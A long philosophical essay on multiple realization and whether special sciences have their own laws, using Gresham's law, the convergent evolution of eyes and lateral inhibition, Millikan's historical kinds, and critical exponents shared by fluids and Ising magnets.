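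In their 1986 paper *Gresham's law or Gresham's fallacy?*, they also argued that adding a fixed rate to the law doesn't rescue it, because nobody has plausibly explained how an official price can persist beside a different market price. Suppose the mint in the earlier example exchanged heavy coins for light ones at par. A trader could swap 90 light coins for 90 heavy ones, have these recoined as 100 light ones, and repeat until the mint was ruined, so no sensible mint would offer this. But if the mint doesn't enforce the rate by trading at it, shopkeepers can charge less to customers who pay in heavy coins.

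Rolnick and Weber's explanation is that using a coin at anything other than its face value is a nuisance, and this matters most in small purchases. Two merchants settling a thousand-dollar debt will take the trouble to work out an 11 percent premium on heavy coins, but a man buying a loaf of bread won't. So undervalued small change tends to disappear, while undervalued large coins usually circulate at a premium.

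Critics have disputed both the history and the explanation. In *Gresham's Law Regained*, Greenfield and Rockoff (1992) reexamined the nineteenth-century American cases and found that a "93 percent version" of the law, presumably one that allows a few exceptions, held in all of them. They inferred that using good money at a premium or bad money at a discount must have been costly. In *Gresham's Law in Nineteenth-Century America* (1995), they looked at greenbacks against gold and at American silver dollars against foreign ones. They report that Gresham's law worked well, while the rival prediction, that dear money would circulate beside cheap money at a varying premium, did not. The two sides therefore disagree about how often the better money stayed in use, but they agree on much of why it would disappear.

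Selgin (1996), in *Salvaging Gresham's Law*, answers the puzzle about the official price differently. Governments need not trade coins at par themselves, because they can punish people who refuse to do so. Buyers who know that a seller must accept either coin will offer the light one. Sellers expect this and set their prices accordingly, so anyone who pays with a heavy coin gives away silver for nothing. Selgin calls this a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a worse result for everybody. He explains the greenbacks in the same way, since Californian authorities refused to enforce the federal law that made people accept them. He objects to Rolnick and Weber's explanation because inconvenience can work against either money. If shops quote their prices in heavy coins, the light coin is the awkward one to use and should be the one that disappears.

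Penalties can have this effect. During the French Revolution the government threatened to execute people who would not trade its paper notes, the assignats, at face value, and the notes displaced silver and gold coins. But Selgin goes too far when he says Gresham's law, properly understood, concerns the unintended results of legislation. Radford mentions no rule that prisoners had to accept every cigarette at the same value, and they still paid with the worse ones. Dutu and colleagues describe another way two monies can pass at the same price without legislation. In the 1390s the Duchess of Brabant had coins made that looked identical to those of her rival, the Count of Flanders, but contained slightly less metal. Ordinary people couldn't tell the coins apart, but moneychangers in such markets could, and they melted the heavier ones and let the lighter ones pass.

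| Case | Better money | Worse money | Fixed rate? | What stayed in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French Revolution | Silver and gold coins | Paper assignats | Yes, by threat of death | Assignats |
| California, Civil War | Gold dollars | Paper greenbacks | No | Gold, with greenbacks at a discount |
| Medieval Italy | Gold florins | Lesser coins | No | Florins |
| Prison camp, rolled tobacco | Machine-made cigarettes | Hand-rolled cigarettes | Yes, by custom | Hand-rolled cigarettes |
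| Prison camp, paper money | Cigarettes | Bully Marks | No, once the mark fell | Cigarettes |

Sorting these cases by material doesn't help predict the result. Paper displaced metal in France but not in California, and in the camp other cigarettes displaced one sort of cigarette, which itself displaced paper. Sorting the cases by whether the rate was fixed predicts the result correctly each time. The table is only an illustration, since economists remember these episodes partly because they fit one side or the other so neatly. The contrast within the camp is the most persuasive, because the prisoners and their circumstances were much the same.

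Governments also often announce rates that people ignore. In 1577 the French body that supervised the mints admitted that the king had been forced to raise the official value of his coins to match what people were already giving for them. But if we count a rate as fixed only when the good money vanished, our reasoning is circular and the law can never fail. We need separate evidence of whether the rate was fixed, such as court records of penalties or, in the camp, the notice boards where prisoners advertised prices in cigarettes.

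### Other things being equal

Economists usually state Gresham's law with the proviso "other things being equal" (*ceteris paribus*). The law has exceptions, so it needs the proviso, but such a proviso can make a law empty. "Bad money drives out good, unless something prevents it" is true whatever happens. Loewer notes that neither Fodor nor anyone else has given a general way to tell outside interference from a counterexample.

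Economists have done this piecemeal for Gresham's law, turning part of the proviso into conditions that one can check. The florin is not a counterexample if the law covers only monies that exchange at a fixed rate. The law is now narrower, and Selgin calls it "far from universally valid" in his handbook chapter *Gresham's Law* (2020), but he says that, with the right qualifications, it helps to explain many important episodes.

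Fodor explains exceptions by saying that some realizers of the cause do not lead to any realizer of the effect. He thinks economists could eliminate the exceptions by recognizing a separate kind of monetary system for every physical realization of money, but they would then have no generalizations left to state. He thinks it is better to keep the general law and use a lower-level science to explain each failure.

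Some exceptions to Gresham's law come from the material of the coins. When an official rate undervalued silver against gold in eighteenth-century Britain, some silver coins stayed in circulation. Selgin explains that gold coins were generally too valuable to serve as small change, and that people could clip silver coins until their metal was worth no more than their face value. Gold's high value for its weight therefore helps explain why the law did not hold strictly.

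But the material does not explain why Gresham's law failed for greenbacks. Fodor could correctly say that a payment in California had a different physical realizer from a payment elsewhere, if the realizer includes everything relevant, down to the brains of the officials who declined to prosecute. However, the physical differences between enforcing a statute and ignoring it are as varied as the physical forms of money. In California, Florence and the camp, the law failed where the two monies could exchange at a rate that people chose, which is an economic description. In these cases an economist can predict where Gresham's law will fail without knowing any physics.

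### Why there is anything except physics

If physical laws determine the motion of every particle in a coin, a merchant and a mint, why do those motions so often amount to the same economic pattern? This puzzle is behind Fodor's question of why there is anything except physics. He wrote in 1997 that he didn't know the answer, and that "I don't even know how to think about why". He suggested that the question was nearly as hard as why there is anything at all.

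Loewer distinguishes two claims about the autonomy of the special sciences. The stronger claim is that there are laws of economics or psychology in addition to the laws of physics, and that the physical facts and laws don't determine them. Loewer attributes this claim to Fodor, partly because Fodor liked to tell a story in which God gives the angels a list of psychological laws and tells them to choose whatever physics will make those laws hold. The weaker claim is that economists and psychologists have their own concepts, evidence and explanations, which they can use without knowing how physics produces the regularities they study.

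Loewer argues against the stronger claim by comparing two imaginary worlds with exactly the same physical facts and physical laws. Gresham's law is an additional law in the first world but not in the second.

1. Fodor accepts that physical events realize every payment and every hoard. So the same payments and hoards occur in both worlds, and good money disappears from circulation in both.
2. The same holds for what would have happened. Suppose it is true in the first world that Germans would not have hoarded gold in the 1920s if their government had not issued so much paper money. Whether this is true depends on physically possible situations in which the government did not issue it, and physics treats those situations alike in both worlds.
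3. Economists in the two worlds therefore have the same evidence and can make the same predictions with the same success.

The additional law makes no difference to anything an economist could observe or use. Loewer grants one possible exception. If Gresham's law is independent of physics, it might still have held if the laws of physics had been different, though nobody can test this.

Defenders of the stronger claim can reply that physics alone would make the regularity look like a coincidence. The philosopher Philip Kitcher gives the example of John Arbuthnot, who found in the early eighteenth century that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of 82 years. One could in principle trace the physical causes of every birth and add up the totals, but this would not show why boys outnumbered girls every year. The biologist R. A. Fisher later explained the pattern by natural selection.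 Loewer agrees that Kitcher is "onto something", but denies that an extra law would help. If the regularity already follows from physics, adding a law of biology can't make it less of a coincidence. If it doesn't follow, physics is incomplete, which Fodor denies.

This argument seems right, and it doesn't change how the special sciences are practiced. A biologist can have excellent evidence for Mendel's laws of inheritance without knowing how physics makes them true. An economist who expects people to hoard undervalued coins likewise needs only a reliable regularity, whether or not it is something over and above physics. The argument also doesn't establish everything Kim wants it to, because a regularity that depends entirely on physics can still hold across very different materials.

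The weaker claim still leaves a version of Fodor's question, which is how such complicated physical systems produce such simple patterns. Loewer thinks the answer must lie within physics, and that explaining heat by the motion of molecules is a start. For money, part of the answer is less mysterious than Fodor suggests. Almost none of the physical details of a coin or cigarette affect which of two monies its owner would rather keep, so differences in those details mostly cancel out or never matter. It is harder to explain why human brains, which also differ in countless physical details, so reliably produce the same preference.

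## Eyes and what a shared function lets us predict

Gresham's law can hold for both silver and tobacco because the people who spend them have similar preferences. Natural selection is the usual candidate for the common cause when very different organs do the same job. Eyes are the standard example, since biologists think that image-forming eyes evolved separately in several groups of animals.

A human eye, like a camera, uses a single lens to focus an image on the retina, a sheet of light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye. Bees and horseshoe crabs have compound eyes, made of many small units that each collect light from a slightly different direction. A scallop has dozens of tiny eyes along the edge of its body, and each forms its image mainly with a curved mirror that reflects light back onto the retina.

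Predicting that a new kind of eye will be for seeing is as uninformative as predicting that a new mousetrap will catch mice. It is harder to say what else we can predict about an eye with an unfamiliar design.

### Shapiro's two corkscrews

Lawrence Shapiro denied that an aluminum corkscrew and a steel one are different realizations, but he thinks some corkscrews do differ in the way that matters. A waiter's corkscrew is a single lever that rests on the rim of the bottle, while a winged corkscrew has two toothed arms that raise the screw when someone pushes them down. In a 2000 paper, Shapiro used such cases to pose a dilemma, which Weiskopf (2011) sets out in *The functional unity of special science kinds*. Either the realizers of a kind differ in the properties that enable them to do its job, or they don't.

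- If they don't differ, as with the aluminum and steel corkscrews, they are not different realizers. The kind is not multiply realized after all, and a scientist can reduce it to the one mechanism its members share.
- If they do differ, as with the waiter's and winged corkscrews, they belong to different kinds, because scientists sort things by their causal powers and by the inductions they support. The general kind then has no laws beyond its definition, such as "corkscrews remove corks."

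Kim accepted that pain has many realizers and denied that it supports laws. Shapiro adds that many supposed examples of multiple realization may not be real examples.

Eyes could fall on either side of the dilemma. Camera eyes and compound eyes both have lenses, so someone who looked only at these might reduce image-forming to having a lens. Scallop eyes rule this out because they form images with a mirror. If the three designs have nothing relevant in common, then Shapiro thinks all we can say about eyes in general is that they are for seeing. He still thinks the category is useful to biologists, because comparing a camera eye with a compound eye helps them find which features of each matter for sight.

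The dilemma requires a way to tell which differences matter. In *On Multiple Realization* (2017), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, Shapiro and Thomas Polger say that two watches are not different realizations just because one has a slightly longer minute hand, but they admit that a general standard is not easy to state. Shapiro has proposed that things count as different realizations only if they differ in more than whatever makes them do the job slightly differently. If one watch runs fast and another slow because their springs differ in length, they are the same sort of watch, whereas a digital watch is a different sort.

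Even with a clear standard, the second half of the dilemma does not follow. Two mechanisms can do the same job in different ways and still share other effects, just as a rocky planet and an icy one can follow the same orbit. Weiskopf claims to have found such an effect in eyes.

### Stripes that aren't there

When a surface shades gradually from dark to light, people see a thin, extra-dark stripe where the shading begins and an extra-bright one where it ends, though the surface has neither. These stripes are called Mach bands, after the physicist Ernst Mach. The usual explanation is lateral inhibition, in which active cells in the eye reduce the signals from their neighbors.

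Suppose, for example, that each cell's signal is the light it receives minus one-fifth of the light that each of its two neighbors receives. The numbers are invented, and the light stays constant beyond both ends of the row.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Signal | 30 | 30 | 28 | 36 | 42 | 48 | 54 | 62 | 60 | 60 |

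Cell 3 receives as much light as cells 1 and 2, but it has a brighter neighbor, so its signal is lower than theirs. Cell 8 has a dimmer neighbor, so its signal is higher than those of cells 9 and 10. These low and high signals are the two stripes. The arithmetic is the same no matter how one cell reduces another's signal.

Cells produce lateral inhibition in quite different ways. The horseshoe crab's nerve fibers branch into a tangle that looks almost random, and they use the chemical messenger histamine. In mammals, cells in an orderly layer connect neighboring light-sensitive cells in precise patterns, and they use GABA. Weiskopf points out that we couldn't expect the crab's mechanism to work in a mammal's retina. Engineers have also built silicon chips that produce lateral inhibition without chemical messengers.

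So a researcher who had studied only cats could have correctly predicted the same pattern in horseshoe crabs. This prediction goes beyond the definition of an eye and holds across mechanisms that seem very different. But it rests on lateral inhibition rather than on both animals' ability to see. She would have to check whether the cells in a new type of eye inhibit one another before she could expect the stripes there. Human touch and hearing also involve lateral inhibition, so the kind that supports her prediction includes some things that aren't eyes and may exclude some eyes.

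Weiskopf also warns that the explanation may be wrong. If the light jumps straight from 50 to 100, the same rule gives the last dim cell a signal of 20 and the first bright cell a signal of 70, so the stripes should be stronger than before. But people do not seem to see Mach bands at sharp edges. The rule is therefore too simple for human vision, and a rule that correctly predicts an animal's nerve signals might not predict what the animal sees.

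How far we can predict also depends on how much detail we want. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argue that multiple realization is often an illusion caused by describing functions coarsely and brains finely. Weiskopf replies that the right level of detail depends on the question. Lateral inhibition is enough to explain why an animal's visual system produces stripes at all. To explain how wide or strong the stripes are, we need to know how the animal's cells inhibit one another, and measurements from a cat are a poor guide to how this works in a crab.

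Shapiro draws a different conclusion from the same example. Polger and Shapiro write in *Evidence and Modality* that his book *The Mind Incarnate* (2004) contrasted the claim that mental states have many realizers with the claim that there are strong constraints on how anything can realize them. Lateral inhibition sharpens contrast, and Shapiro thinks it recurs because there are few good ways to build a visual system, an idea close to Block's Disney Principle. Weiskopf answers that the constraint applies to what the cells do, and that many mechanisms can satisfy it. They disagree about whether this is multiple realization, but either account gives us some reason to expect lateral inhibition in the next eye that biologists examine.

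### Selection by effects

Rosenberg (2001) argues in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* that Shapiro underestimates how common multiple realization is because he overlooks its main source, natural selection. Selection favors structures only for their effects, as Block also observed, so different structures with the same effects may all persist. They don't need to do a job equally well, only well enough for their owners to survive. As organisms become larger and more complicated, the number of ways to do the same job grows.

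A nerve circuit of three units produces the rhythm for part of a lobster's digestion. According to Weiskopf, researchers simulated versions of this circuit with different numbers, types and strengths of connections, and about a fifth of them produced a broadly similar rhythm. Under stricter criteria, 452,516 of the simulated circuits matched what biologists observe in real lobsters. If selection acted only on the rhythm, it could not have favored one of these circuits over another.

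Rosenberg also thinks that competition keeps adding new realizers. When a prey animal evolves a better defense, its predators come under pressure to evolve a way around it, which in turn puts pressure on the prey. He expects evolution, given enough time, to find a new way of performing almost any function. His example is the claim that all genes are made of DNA, which biologists had to change to "DNA or RNA" after the discovery of retroviruses. The chemical similarity of DNA and RNA might explain their shared function, but prions, the proteins that cause mad cow disease, pass on their shape without either molecule. If we count this as heredity, not all hereditary molecules have that chemistry in common.

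Replying that a prion is not a gene would save the generalization about genes, but only because we had decided in advance that nothing with a different chemistry could count as a gene.

Rosenberg concludes that a statement linking a function to a type of structure is at best temporarily true. He thinks this rules out the reductions that Shapiro hoped for, and that they are even less likely in psychology because cognition is much more complicated than vision or digestion. But he doesn't think it vindicates autonomy in its usual form. He agrees with Shapiro that functional kinds support no laws beyond their definitions, and he objects that sorting things by function, which Shapiro defends, only identifies what scientists have to explain. Defenders of the special sciences also want to use kinds like "eye" and "pain" in explanations, so Rosenberg thinks they need to show how a science can explain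 things without laws of its own.

Philip Kitcher's explanation of why genes on different chromosomes are inherited independently suggests what such an account might look like. He describes a process in which things come in pairs, the members of each pair may swap matching parts, and one member of each pair goes on to the next stage. Suppose one pair is A and a, and another is B and b. If the choice from one pair doesn't affect the choice from the other, each of the four combinations AB, Ab, aB and ab has a probability of one-quarter. Kitcher says this explanation doesn't depend on what genes are made of, so anyone who finds another process of this sort can expect independence there too. As with lateral inhibition, they have to establish that the new case fits the description, and most of the prediction then follows by calculation.

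Rosenberg's argument is a bigger problem for laws than for induction. He notes that "temporarily" can mean millions of years. A biologist predicting what she will find in next year's specimens can rely on a regularity that will lapse in ten million years, although it would not qualify as a law. A more pressing problem for her is that selection may already have produced several realizers, and it gives her no reason to expect them to be alike in ways that don't affect survival.

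### Papineau's defense

The philosopher David Papineau thinks selection can explain why a kind with many realizers obeys a law. According to Millikan's *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (1999), he and Graham Macdonald both began in 1992 from an apparent coincidence. Suppose one physical condition regularly leads to another, but by a different mechanism in each species. If the mechanisms have nothing in common, it is strange that they all produce the same result.

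They answer that each mechanism exists because it has that result. Papineau's example is pain. Bodily damage causes pain, and pain causes an animal to avoid the source of the damage. The states that do this may be very different in an octopus and a human. But in both lineages, animals that avoided what injured them tended to leave more offspring, so selection preserved whatever state produced the avoidance. Learning can have the same effect within one lifetime, since people and animals repeat what works. Papineau thinks cultural selection can too, when a group needs to achieve some end and has several ways to do it.

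Realizers that differ internally can still share a cause in the past, which answers Kim's claim that regularities among mental states could hold only if their realizers had something relevant in common. Like Block's argument about anxiety, this explanation also supports a prediction about new cases, namely that any species that evolved where injury was common will avoid sources of damage. Papineau said in an interview with Richard Marshall that biology and economics have genuine laws, though not strict ones.

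The problem is that this prediction is about the same effect that led selection to preserve the state. As with the octopuses, we learn little by predicting avoidance if we already count a state as pain partly because it causes avoidance. Millikan finds the same problem in another of Papineau's examples, that all hot-water heaters have thermostats, though of different designs. The heater in her childhood home was a tank over a coal furnace and had no thermostat. If we refuse to call it a hot-water heater for that reason, we make the law true by definition.

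### One prediction or an open-ended range

Mark Couch found a similar shortage of laws when he examined eyes. In *Functional Properties and Convergence in Biology* (2005), he argued that biologists make broad claims about separately evolved solutions when they discuss evolution in general, but are often more cautious in their specialized work. Godman (2015), in *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It*, quotes Couch's view that we can group all eyes as "light receptors", but it is hardly informative to learn that they respond to light, and only a few other generalizations hold across all the designs.

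Godman concludes that a kind whose members share only a selected function supports only one prediction or very few. She thinks this is a serious defect because scientists value kinds that support open-ended projectibility, meaning many predictions beyond the function that defines the kind. Papineau acknowledged that typical natural kinds figure in many laws, but Godman says he doesn't treat this as decisive.

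The idea goes back to John Stuart Mill, who reserved the capitalized word "Kind" for classes whose members share an unknown multitude of properties. His example was horses, which share the features by which we recognize them and a great many others, some still undiscovered. White horses are not a Kind, because apart from what all horses have in common, they share only their color and whatever causes it or results from it.

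Godman cares less about how many properties the members of a kind share than about whether we can expect them to share more. Suppose a vet discovers that an enzyme in one horse's liver breaks down a new drug. She can reasonably expect to find the enzyme in other horses, whatever their color, even though nobody had thought to look for it before. In the earlier formula for jadeite and nephrite, *r* was our credence that a common factor fixes a property in both cases. For horses, *r* is high even when we choose the property at random, but for eyes as a functional kind, it is high only for properties connected with seeing.

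The properties connected with seeing are more interesting than Couch's remark suggests. Light spreads out slightly when it passes through an opening. If the opening is D wide and the light has a wavelength of λ, an eye can't distinguish points that are closer together, as seen from the eye, than an angle of roughly

λ / D radians.

The smallest angle an eye can resolve is roughly the wavelength of light divided by the width of the eye's opening. Green light has a wavelength of about 0.0005 millimeters, so the limit for a human pupil 2.5 millimeters wide is 0.0002 radians, or about a hundredth of a degree. Each unit in a bee's eye is only about 0.025 millimeters wide, so its limit is about one degree, or twice the width of the full moon. The same rule applies to a scallop's eye, which uses a mirror, because the limit depends on the width of the opening and not on what focuses the light. Someone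 who found an unfamiliar kind of eye could therefore measure its opening to put a limit on how sharply it sees, though it may see less sharply because other things can blur the image.

This result combines the definition of an eye with a fact about light that physicists had to discover, so it is not part of the definition itself. Weiskopf makes the same point with a simpler fact, that eyes take in light. We might now treat this as obvious, but it had to be discovered, since some ancient theories held that the eye sees by sending out rays. What counts as an eye has also changed with research. Weiskopf cites a book on animal eyes by Michael Land and Dan-Eric Nilsson, who exclude the light-sensitive organs of earthworms because these can't form an image of the surroundings.

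Godman's objection still holds, but in a narrower form than her phrase "one-off generalizations" suggests. A shared function can support several predictions, but each needs its own reason, such as the physics of light or the usefulness of sharper contrast. The shared function gives us no general reason to expect that a property found in human eyes will also be found in scallop eyes. Godman also objects that Weiskopf's functional kinds support only what follows deductively from a model. The table of signals illustrates her point. The stripes follow from the rule by arithmetic, so someone who already knew that an eye obeyed the rule would not need to study cats, though someone who didn't know this would still learn something from studying cats.

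### Moths, eagles and the 1969 Valiant

Common ancestry does support generalizing from one case to others. A moth's wing and an eagle's wing do the same job, but their last common ancestor had no wings. If we learn that one moth's wings have tiny scales that rub off when touched, we can expect the same of other moths, but not of eagles. Shared function still supports some predictions about both, such as that the wings push air downward to keep the animal up, but far fewer than common ancestry does.

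Biologists call traits homologous when animals inherited them from a common ancestor, and analogous when the traits do the same job but evolved separately. In *The importance of homology for biology and philosophy* (2007), Brigandt and Griffiths say that instances of a homologous trait share many properties across organisms, and that this similarity has a causal basis. A young moth, for example, develops its wings under the influence of genes inherited from earlier moths, and those genes affect much more than the ability to fly.

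Eyes have both sorts of similarity. Camera, compound and mirror eyes evolved separately, but their light-sensitive cells all use proteins called opsins, which animals inherited from an ancestor that lived before any of these designs existed. So a biologist who found opsins in human eyes could have predicted them in scallops' eyes. The prediction would not extend to a silicon retina, though a silicon retina may have lateral inhibition. We would also have little reason to extend it to a Martian's eye.

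Millikan uses the difference to distinguish eternal kinds from historical kinds. Members of an eternal kind are alike because of their own nature. A chemist who correctly measures the boiling point of one pure sample of diethyl ether knows it for every other pure sample, wherever it comes from. Members of a historical kind are alike because of their relations to one another. Usually they have been copied from one another or from the same models, and have developed in the same continuing environment.

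Her example is a car, the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. Workers with similar training built every Valiant to the same plan, on the same or similar machines. Mechanics later replaced worn parts with similar ones, and the cars met similar conditions. An owner could therefore predict that the fenders would rust before the rest of the body, or that the engine would probably not burn oil until about 100,000 miles. These were good predictions because similar production, repairs and conditions had made the cars alike, even though no law of nature does so and no chemist could have worked out these facts from the definition of a car.

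Historical kinds have exceptions because copying is imperfect and environments change. Manx cats have no tails, but we can still reasonably infer from one ordinary cat's tail that the next cat will have one. Millikan's account therefore explains the exceptions without Fodor's appeal to different realizers. It also explains why jade is a poor kind for induction. Jadeite and nephrite have many properties in common, but for separate reasons, so a correct prediction from one to the other is luck.

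Millikan doubts that selection for the same function can take the place of a shared history. Fish, penguins, alligators and otters swim with very similar motions, though they use quite different bones and muscles. She accepts that selection explains how one function came to have several realizers, but denies that it makes the animals alike in anything else. She adds that frogs also live in water but don't swim like fish. She thinks humans, apes, Martians and robots must therefore have separate psychologies.

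Kim would separate them too, but he draws the boundary around a shared mechanism, while Millikan draws it around a shared history. The two usually coincide, because copying tends to reproduce mechanisms, but they can diverge when people learn. Millikan points out that people get what they want from others by charm, threats or tears, and get to New York by several routes. Because people are born with broadly similar needs and learn in similar ways, we can predict that a lonely person will look for company without knowing how she will do it. Millikan's claim about robots applies only if nobody copied the principles of their design from humans.

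Her argument would be stronger if it allowed for degrees. The optical limit applies to eyes with no shared history, and it holds for the same reason in each, which is what she requires of a proper kind. But there are few such reasons for eyes as a whole, so a biologist who wants to predict many things about a new eye should look for its closest relatives. Godman notes that choosing relatives involves a compromise, since a wider kind covers more animals but supports fewer predictions about each. What we learn about lemurs, for example, supports many predictions about other lemurs but fewer about primates in general.

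### When the mechanism changes

Ancestry would be an even better reply to Kim if it supported many predictions after the realizers had changed. Ereshefsky (2012), in *Homology thinking*, suggests that homology can account for multiple realization in biology, because a trait can persist in a lineage while evolution replaces the mechanism that produces it. According to Godman, Ereshefsky's example is the spaces between the fingers and toes of four-limbed animals. In the ancestral mechanism, the cells between the developing digits die. In salamanders and newts, whose digits share the same ancestry, the digits instead grow faster than the tissue between them.

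Godman accepts the history but denies that it produces a kind that supports open-ended predictions. Homologous traits support many predictions because they share inherited genes and ways of developing. When evolution replaces many of these, the traits become less alike. She says a salamander's limbs and a duck's share few features of form, development or behavior. She thinks the only kinds that have many realizers and still support many predictions are ones that people copy from one another, such as religious traditions.

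It is plausible that replacing a mechanism usually reduces what we can predict. The salamander and the duck are weak evidence for this, because their lineages separated over 300 million years ago and much else has changed since. Limbs can also diverge without a new mechanism. Ducks have webbed feet and chickens don't, because less of the tissue between a duck's toes dies, but both birds use the ancestral mechanism. A better test would compare two pairs of species that separated at about the same time, one pair in which a species has evolved a new mechanism and one in which both species have kept the old one. If Godman is right, a biologist who had studied one species from each pair would make more mistakes about the other species' limbs in the pair with the new mechanism. If she did about equally well with both pairs, that would support Ereshefsky's proposal.

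## Fluids and magnets that obey one law at the critical point

In biology, most predictions that survive a change of mechanism are rough. In one case from physics, a number measured in a fluid predicts a number for a magnet, often to within a few percent. The fluid is measured near the temperature at which liquid and vapor become indistinguishable, and the magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism.

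### What vanishes at the critical point

Suppose a strong sealed vessel holds water with vapor above it. As the vessel gets hotter, the liquid becomes less dense, while more water evaporates and the vapor becomes denser. With the right amount of water inside, the two densities meet at 374°C. The surface between the liquid and vapor disappears, and the vessel holds a single fluid. This is the critical point, the highest temperature and pressure at which liquid and vapor can coexist. Carbon dioxide reaches its critical point at 31°C.

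Physicists call the quantity that shrinks to zero the order parameter. In a fluid it is the density of the liquid minus the density of the vapor. In a magnet it is the magnetization, which weakens with heat and vanishes at the magnet's own critical temperature, T_c. Close to that temperature, the order parameter is proportional to

(1 − T/T_c)^β,

with T measured from absolute zero. The number β is a critical exponent, and it determines how suddenly the difference vanishes. If β is 1/2, the difference halves each time the distance to the critical temperature falls to a quarter. If β is 1/3, the distance has to fall to an eighth.

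In 1945 the chemist E. A. Guggenheim compared eight fluids: neon, argon, krypton, xenon, nitrogen, oxygen, carbon monoxide and methane. He divided each fluid's temperature and densities by their values at its critical point, and the results fell close to a single curve. A set of university lecture notes, *Law of corresponding states*, gives the curve as

(liquid density − vapor density) / critical density ≈ (7/2)(1 − T/T_c)^(1/3).

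At 10 percent below the critical temperature, a fluid's liquid and vapor densities differ by about 1.6 times its critical density. Someone who had plotted these densities against temperature for argon could have predicted methane's densities after measuring only its critical temperature and critical density. Guggenheim had no theory that gave the exponent 1/3, but his eight fluids were varied, which is some reason to expect a ninth fluid of a similar sort to follow the same curve.

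The equation that Johannes van der Waals proposed in 1873 already explained why fluids should agree. When we scale each quantity in this way, the equation contains no constant that depends on the material, so it predicts one curve for all fluids, but the curve is wrong. The equation treats each molecule as responding to the average of all the others. Near the critical point, this leads to m³ = ctm, where *m* is the order parameter, *t* is 1 − T/T_c and *c* is a constant. When *m* is not zero, m = √(ct), so β is 1/2. *Thermodynamic Properties of the van der Waals Fluid* (2014) confirms that the equation's exponents agree poorly with experiment.

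### The same exponent in magnets

The magnets that match fluids are uniaxial, which means that each atom's magnetism can point only in either direction along a single axis. Physicists represent them with the Ising model, a grid of arrows, each pointing up or down, in which neighboring arrows have less energy when they point the same way. The model also represents a fluid if we divide space into small cells and let "up" stand for a crowded cell and "down" for a sparse one.

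Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, calculated two other exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model very precisely. A standard formula gives β ≈ 0.3264 from these values. The measurements in the table come from two surveys of experiments, *Ising Universality in Three Dimensions* and *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems*.

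| System | What shrinks to zero | Measured β |
|---|---|---|
| A fluid and its vapor, one experiment | Difference in density | 0.324 ± 0.002 |
| A fluid and its vapor, another experiment | Difference in density | 0.341 ± 0.002 |
| Isobutyric acid mixed with water | Difference in composition between two layers | 0.326 ± 0.003 |
| Iron fluoride | Alternating magnetic order | 0.325 ± 0.002 |
| Dysprosium aluminum garnet | Alternating magnetic order | 0.33 ± 0.01 |
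| Manganese chloride | Magnetic order | 0.297 ± 0.003 |

Most of the values in the surveys lie between 0.31 and 0.34, but some don't. The value for manganese chloride differs from the theoretical value by about ten times its stated error. Either the experimenters underestimated the error or the material did not behave as an Ising magnet over the range they measured.

The agreement does not extend to every property. Iron fluoride loses its magnetic order at about −195°C, which no one could have worked out from the critical temperature of water. The agreement also does not extend to every magnet. In ordinary iron the atoms' magnetism can point in any direction, and the theoretical exponent for such magnets is about 0.37. Without a theory, a physicist who knew only about fluids could not have predicted which magnets would match them.

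### How the details drop out

The theory is the renormalization group, which Kenneth Wilson developed in the early 1970s. Despite the name, it is a procedure for describing the same system at larger and larger scales. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Write down the energy of the system in terms of its arrows. Include the terms peculiar to the material, such as a weak force between arrows two cells apart.
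2. Divide the grid into blocks two cells wide, each containing eight arrows. Replace each block with one arrow that points the way most of the eight do, and toss a coin if there is a tie.
3. Work out the energy rule for the new arrows that produces the same large-scale behavior. The strengths of its various terms will have changed.
4. Repeat, doubling the scale each time, and see which terms grow and which shrink.
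5. Do the same for another material and compare.

At most temperatures, thermal jostling produces patches of agreeing arrows only up to a certain size. Once the blocks are larger than that, the system looks either uniform or random. At the critical temperature there are patches of every size, so the system looks much the same at each scale, and the energy rule settles into a form that further rounds leave unchanged, which physicists call a fixed point.

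Different materials start with different rules but arrive at the same fixed point, because the terms that distinguish them shrink as the length scale grows. The exponents in the second survey imply that the most persistent of these terms keeps a little over half its strength each time the scale doubles, and about 0.3 percent of its original strength after ten doublings. Ten doublings take us from the spacing between molecules to roughly a third of a micrometer, slightly less than the wavelength of visible light. Fluids near the critical point turn milky because they contain fluctuations of about this size, which scatter light.

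A small departure from the critical temperature grows instead. According to the figures of Chang and colleagues, each doubling multiplies it by 3.005. A doubling also multiplies the order parameter, in the rescaled units, by 1.432. Because the rule is the same at both scales, a system 3.005 times as far from its critical temperature must have an order parameter 1.432 times as large. So

3.005^β = 1.432,

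which gives β ≈ 0.326. Nothing in this calculation depends on what the system is made of.

Only a few features affect the fixed point. One is the number of dimensions. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* gives β as exactly 1/8 for arrows in a flat layer. Another is symmetry. In the arrow model, turning every arrow upside down leaves the energy unchanged. Iron has a larger symmetry because its atoms' magnetism can point in any direction. The range of the forces also matters. If they weaken slowly enough with distance, each arrow responds to so many others that averaging becomes accurate, and β returns to 1/2.

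The blocks are a good way to picture the process, but philosophers disagree about whether they explain why fluids and magnets obey the same law. Franklin (2017) argues in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality* that they don't explain it adequately, but that an approach replacing the arrows with a smoothly varying field does.

### Fluids that seem to disagree

Some physicists doubt that fluids belong in the same class as the Ising model. *Long-range correlations in the statistical theory of critical fluid* (2019) cites many fluid measurements between 0.34 and 0.36, and one of 0.385 for heptane, and concludes that fluids need their own class.

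The usual answer is that the power law is exact only in the limit, as the temperature approaches critical. Further away, the shrinking terms still contribute. Suppose that in some fluid the order parameter is proportional to

t^0.326 × (1 + √t).

The exponent 1/2 in the correction is close to the theoretical value, but the correction's strength is invented. With these values, an experimenter who calculates β from measurements about 1 percent below the critical temperature would get about 0.37. From measurements about 0.01 percent below it, she would get about 0.33.

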